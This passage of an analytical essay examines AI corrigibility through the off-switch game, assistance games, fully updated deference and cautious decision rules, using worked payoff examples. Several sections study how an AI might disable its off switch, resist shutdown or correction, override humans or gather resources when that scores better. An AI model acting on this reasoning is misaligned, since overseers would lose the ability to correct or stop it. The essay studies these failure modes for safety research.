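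Such beings might have norms, and Bostrom thinks a newcomer would have reason to respect them. One reason is prudential, since these beings might treat the newcomer according to how it behaves. Others are moral. For example, if a traveller's companions in a sleeping compartment want the window open, he may have reason to leave it open even if he is strong enough to close it. Bostrom also recommends humility to humans, and thinks we should build any superintelligence to be a "good cosmic citizen". He expects it to understand the reasons for this better than we do.

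If Bostrom is right, a system far above every human could still be a beginner by cosmic standards. But his argument depends on four assumptions: that the host exists, that its members agree on enough to have norms, that those norms cover what happens here, and that the newcomer can work out what they are. If each has an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 41 per cent. Signals between distant civilisations could take thousands of years, which would make it hard to agree on rules or punish anyone for breaking them, and Bostrom allows that the host's members might be in conflict.

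A prudent system might act on a much smaller probability if enough were at stake, but it would still have to know which conduct the host favours. Bostrom suggests that the host would probably dislike delays that greatly raised the chance that humans never build a superintelligence. A host might reward boldness, and a system with no evidence either way could not tell whether fear of the host was a reason to stop or to hurry.

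Bostrom also points out that some prudential reasons for obeying cosmic norms depend on uncertainty that a better-informed civilisation might no longer have. A system that became convinced it was alone would lose those reasons. Deferring to the host is also different from deferring to people. Bostrom imagines a system that would shut itself down if it concluded that the host preferred this, but the same system might override humans if it concluded that the host preferred that.

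### When asking is better than acting

The AI researcher Stuart Russell looks for a reason for restraint in the machine's ignorance of what people want. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he argues that a capable machine with a fixed objective would acquire resources and resist interference, because both help it achieve the objective. He proposes that machines should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those are, and learn about them from human behaviour.

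*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, models this as a simple game. A robot has thought of an action but is unsure how much good it would do a human. It can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and let her decide. If she always approves what is good for her and blocks what is bad, the robot never does worse on average by asking, and it does strictly better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad for her.

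*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells Russell's example of an assistant called Rob, which is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking is equally likely to be worth any value from −40 to 60 to her. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60 per cent chance that she approves, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90, booking without asking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so Rob still has a reason to ask, but only a slight one.

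People make mistakes, though. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery, which should not offer the child an off switch. To see how much error a system should tolerate, suppose a plan is worth +10 with probability *p* and −10 otherwise. An overseer approves or blocks it, and makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad. On average, the two options are worth

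acting: 10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1)

asking: 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e).

Asking the overseer is better than acting exactly when the overseer's error rate, *e*, is lower than the system's own chance of being wrong if it goes ahead, 1 − *p*.

| System's confidence in the plan | Value of acting | Value of asking someone who errs 10% of the time | Highest error rate at which asking pays |
|---|---|---|---|
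| 60% | 2 | 5 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 7 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 8.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 8.9 | 1% |

(Below 50 per cent, the alternative to asking is to do nothing, and asking is better only if *e* is less than *p*.)

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) finds that, in a range of games, an agent will not ask a human who picks the worst option often enough, however uncertain the agent is. But *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human is fallible, a robot has a reason to leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

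The example makes the overseer less useful than Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do. They assume that people mostly go wrong when little is at stake, which would make them more worth consulting on important plans. The example also favours consultation by assuming that asking has no downside. If the delay reduces the payoff by half a point, a system that is 95 per cent confident gains nothing by consulting even an infallible overseer.

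The outcome also depends on whether the system's confidence is accurate. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure of plans that succeed only 60 per cent of the time, and its overseer errs 10 per cent of the time. It will act without asking and earn an average of 2, when asking would have earned 5. Designers might try to prevent this by making the system more doubtful than its evidence warrants. But if its plans succeed 95 per cent of the time and it believes they succeed only 60 per cent of the time, it will consult even an overseer who errs 30 per cent of the time, and earn 6.5 instead of 9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one ineffective.

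### Ignorant compared with whom

In the off-switch game, the human knows how good the action is and the robot does not. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let each of them know something the other doesn't. In their example, a woman wants an assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

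| Her system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she does best to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which is worth 1 on average. The assistant can do better by running old code without asking, since that risks little, and asking only about new code. This is worth 1.75. So an assistant will sometimes act without asking her even if it has exactly her goals and she is perfectly rational.

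Garber and colleagues also prove that if the assistant knows everything the human knows, it never needs to ask, even if both are ignorant of most of what matters. A superintelligence could therefore be aware that it knows almost nothing about distant galaxies or the future, and still have no reason to consult people who know even less. The argument that it would recognise the limits of its knowledge is about how much larger the world is than the system, but whether it would defer depends on whether anyone else knows what it doesn't.

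Giving the human more information is not always safe. Garber and colleagues found cases in which the assistant deferred less when the human knew more or the assistant knew less. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information could also reduce deference. Their model covers a single decision, with a rational human and no penalty for asking.

People might still know more than a superintelligence about one subject, what they themselves want. Russell notes that AI researchers accepted in the 1980s that their systems would be uncertain about facts, but mostly went on treating the objective as known. Uncertainty about facts affects a system quite differently from uncertainty about its objective. A system with the fixed goal of making paperclips that does not know the price of steel will look it up. If it does not know whether the factory's owner plans to switch it off, that uncertainty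 gives it a reason to guard the switch. It might still listen to the owner if she knew a fact it lacked, such as that a machine was about to catch fire, but only because the information would help it make paperclips.

Even uncertainty about values restrains a system only while it can learn more about them. Russell points out that if nothing could resolve the uncertainty, the system could average over the possibilities and pursue the result as a definite goal. A machine that is 70 per cent sure people want hospitals and 30 per cent sure they want parks, and that can never find out, would pursue a single goal that gives hospitals 70 per cent of the weight and parks 30 per cent.

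*The Specification Trap* (2025) questions a more basic assumption, that a utility function can describe someone's values at all. A system can be unsure which function is right and still assume that one exists. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that some values, such as liberty and equality, have no common measure. If he was right, the function the system is trying to learn doesn't exist. The system would probably settle on one anyway, as the coin learner settled on a bias of 60 per cent when its list didn't include a fair coin.

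### Once the system has learned enough

An AI that defers to people because it is ignorant of human values may stop deferring once it learns them. The forum article *updated deference* calls this the problem of "fully updated deference". If people know something about a morally uncertain AI's true goal that the AI does not, it would do better to learn this by observing them and then pursue the goal itself than to let them switch it off.

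In the worked example, a system that is 60 per cent confident in a plan expects a payoff of 5 from asking an overseer who errs 10 per cent of the time. Suppose it could instead disable its off switch, study people for a year, and then tell good plans from bad with an error rate of 1 per cent. Its own later judgement would replace the overseer's, so the same formula gives 10(0.6 − 0.01), or 5.9. If the year of study reduces its expected payoff by less than 0.9, it will prefer to study. It can foresee this from the start, so it has a reason to protect itself before it has learned anything.

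Designers could try to make the system believe that human behaviour reveals little about its true goal. But the system was willing to be switched off only because it expected people to pursue that goal well without it. If their behaviour tells it nothing about the goal, it has no reason to expect them to pursue it well. *updated deference* concludes that a sufficiently intelligent AI with moral uncertainty would resist correction in essentially the same way as one with a fixed goal.

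Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known critic of his approach, argued about this in an exchange reported in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell replied that "keep observing" is also an action, so the reasoning of the off-switch game applies to it. Unless observing is guaranteed to be harmless, the system should let people stop it. He also thought the objection relied on a badly designed machine. The post imagines an AI that is sure people want the universe full of paperclips and is unsure only about their favourite colour, so it asks for the colour and then goes ahead. Russell said this could happen only if the AI's makers had given every other human goal a probability of zero. He added that if acting on the AI's final picture of human values gave people 99.9 per cent of the possible benefit, they would still be much better off than on their own.

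Yudkowsky answered that a system stops exploring when it expects no further evidence worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. He believes that any learning rule people can now write down would lead a superintelligence to values far from human ones. People would never need to switch off a machine built with a perfect rule, but it would still not let them do so.

The post concludes that the dispute depends on whether the system could end up with a mistaken view of human values that cannot be corrected. In the worked example, a system that is rightly 99 per cent confident does people no harm by ignoring an overseer who errs 10 per cent of the time. The danger comes from a system that is wrong about its own accuracy, which is the case people want an off switch for. Bayes' rule does not protect against this error, because it compares only the possibilities the system already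 considers.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that a programming error as small as a reversed sign in the machine's model of what people value can lead it to ignore commands to shut down. To avoid all such failures, the machine would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and no computer could reason through that many possibilities exactly. Russell's remedy of starting with a wide range of possible goals is right in principle, but nobody knows how to make the range wide enough.

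In the 2022 debate, the post said that nobody knew how to train modern AI systems the way Russell proposed. That is now out of date. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), a method called AssistanceZero has since become the first to work at scale, helping in the video game Minecraft, where there were more than 10^400 possible goals. This answers the engineering complaint, but not the worry about goals missing from the range the system considers.

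### Doubting oneself and refusing to ask

The off-switch result resembles I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that an agent maximising expected utility never expects to do worse by taking free information before it decides. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, points out that the theorem also requires the agent to be certain that it will update its credences by Bayes' rule. If the agent gives any probability to failing to do so, it should refuse free information in some situations.

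A system that understood its own limits better could have *less* reason to consult people, because it might expect to respond badly to what they told it. Similarly, a patient who knows that she panics at ambiguous test results, and would insist on a needless operation, may be right to decline the test. According to Neth, an advanced AI would plausibly realise that it is a physical system whose updating on new evidence can go wrong. Exact updating can also require more computation than even powerful machines can perform.

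The same is true if it doubts how well it understands them. Suppose it is 95 per cent confident in a plan and its overseer never errs, but it mistakes her "yes" for "no", or the reverse, 6 per cent of the time. Its misunderstandings have the same effect as errors on her part, and 6 per cent is above the 5 per cent limit, so it should act without asking.

### Ignorance as a reason to acquire more

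A system that knows it is ignorant also has a reason to find out more, and in the worked example that reason is stronger when the system is less confident in its plan. Acting at once is worth 10(2*p* − 1) points. If the system could first learn for certain whether the plan was good, it would go ahead only if it was, which is worth 10*p*. It should therefore be willing to give up as many as 10(1 − *p*) points for the answer, which is half a point at 95 per cent confidence and 4 points at 60 per cent.

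A system that knows the world is larger than its own knowledge has at least as direct a reason to expand as to hold back. To learn more, it needs instruments, computers and energy, and it needs to stay switched on. Socrates could question only people who were willing to talk to him, but a powerful system could read private messages or run experiments on whole towns. It might also gather resources as insurance against dangers it cannot identify. It would never run out of things to learn, because longer forecasts need ever finer measurements and no system can record all of the surroundings it is part of.

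Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. In their game, the robot can learn about the objective only from the human's decision. If it has other sources of information, it may have a reason to disable its off switch, consult them, and then decide whether to act.

The formula for the value of an answer also limits how much searching is worthwhile. If a system could gain or lose 10 points, no answer is worth more than 5, so a system with modest aims would soon have learned enough. One that planned to reorganise an economy could justify a huge search, because far more would be at stake.

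Ignorance can restrain a machine that cares about human preferences. Russell describes work by Rohin Shah and colleagues on robots that avoid changing parts of the world whose value they do not know. A cleaning robot that cannot tell whether a heap of papers matters will leave it alone, since someone may have put it there on purpose. Even a robot that knows nothing about a person's preferences can help her by giving her more options. The paperclip maker may be just as aware of how little it knows about the papers, but it has no such reason to leave them alone.

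### Rules that favour caution

So far the system has chosen whatever is worth most on average. That rule requires a single value for *p*, and a system facing something entirely new may have no good basis for choosing one. Suppose its evidence supports anything from 0.4 to 0.9, and its overseer errs 45 per cent of the time. If it uses the midpoint, 0.65, acting is worth 3, asking 2 and doing nothing 0, so it acts. A more cautious rule would judge each option by its lowest expected value within the range. Acting is then worth −2, asking −0.5 and doing nothing 0, so the system does nothing. If the overseer errs only 10 per cent of the time, the system asks under either rule.

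This restraint depends on doing nothing being safe. Suppose the plan is to reinforce a dam, there is no time to ask anyone, and a flood would have a value of −20 if the dam stayed as it is. If the evidence is consistent with any chance of a flood from 1 to 30 per cent, the lowest expected value of doing nothing is −6. The lowest for acting is −2, so the cautious rule now favours acting, even though a flood may be very unlikely. A system that takes its own ignorance seriously can also imagine an unforeseen disaster following from any course, including inaction. If every option has the same worst case, the rule does not distinguish between them.

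Cautious rules can also make a system avoid information, as Neth warns. Suppose a fair coin lies under a cup, and a bet wins 12 if it shows heads and loses 10 if it shows tails. The bet is worth 1 on average. Someone offers to tell the system, for free, whether "the coin shows heads" and "there is life on Europa" match, meaning that both are true or both are false. The system's probability for life on Europa, a moon of Jupiter, is anything from 0.1 to 0.9. If it learns that the statements match, the coin shows heads exactly if there is life on Europa, so its probability for heads also ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. The same happens if it learns that they differ. Either way, the bet's worst expected value is then −7.8, and the system will turn it down. Since it can foresee this, it prefers to bet without hearing the answer.

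A system could have a similar reason not to ask what people want. Some decision rules give extra weight to bad outcomes whose probabilities are known. Neth describes the same effect for these rules, because they also give extra weight to the risk that new evidence will mislead. A referee suggested that developers should not build AI that follows such rules. Neth replies that many people are themselves averse to such risks and might want their machines to be too.

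*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for another approach, with preferences that leave some options unranked and utilities in which no amount of a lesser good can outweigh a greater one. A system that ranked obeying shutdown commands above everything else would not disobey one to make any number of paperclips. But it could also justify using any amount of resources to slightly reduce its chance of missing such a command, so its remaining uncertainty would again be a reason to acquire more.

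Schwitzgebel's cautious system would often refrain from doing what it thought best simply because the action would be disruptive, without calculating in this way. Developers might be able to train such a habit. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports AI researcher Paul Christiano's suggestion that training a system by rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown could make it stably willing to accept correction. If that worked, the system could go on accepting correction after it had stopped being uncertain, because its restraint would have come from its training rather than its uncertainty.
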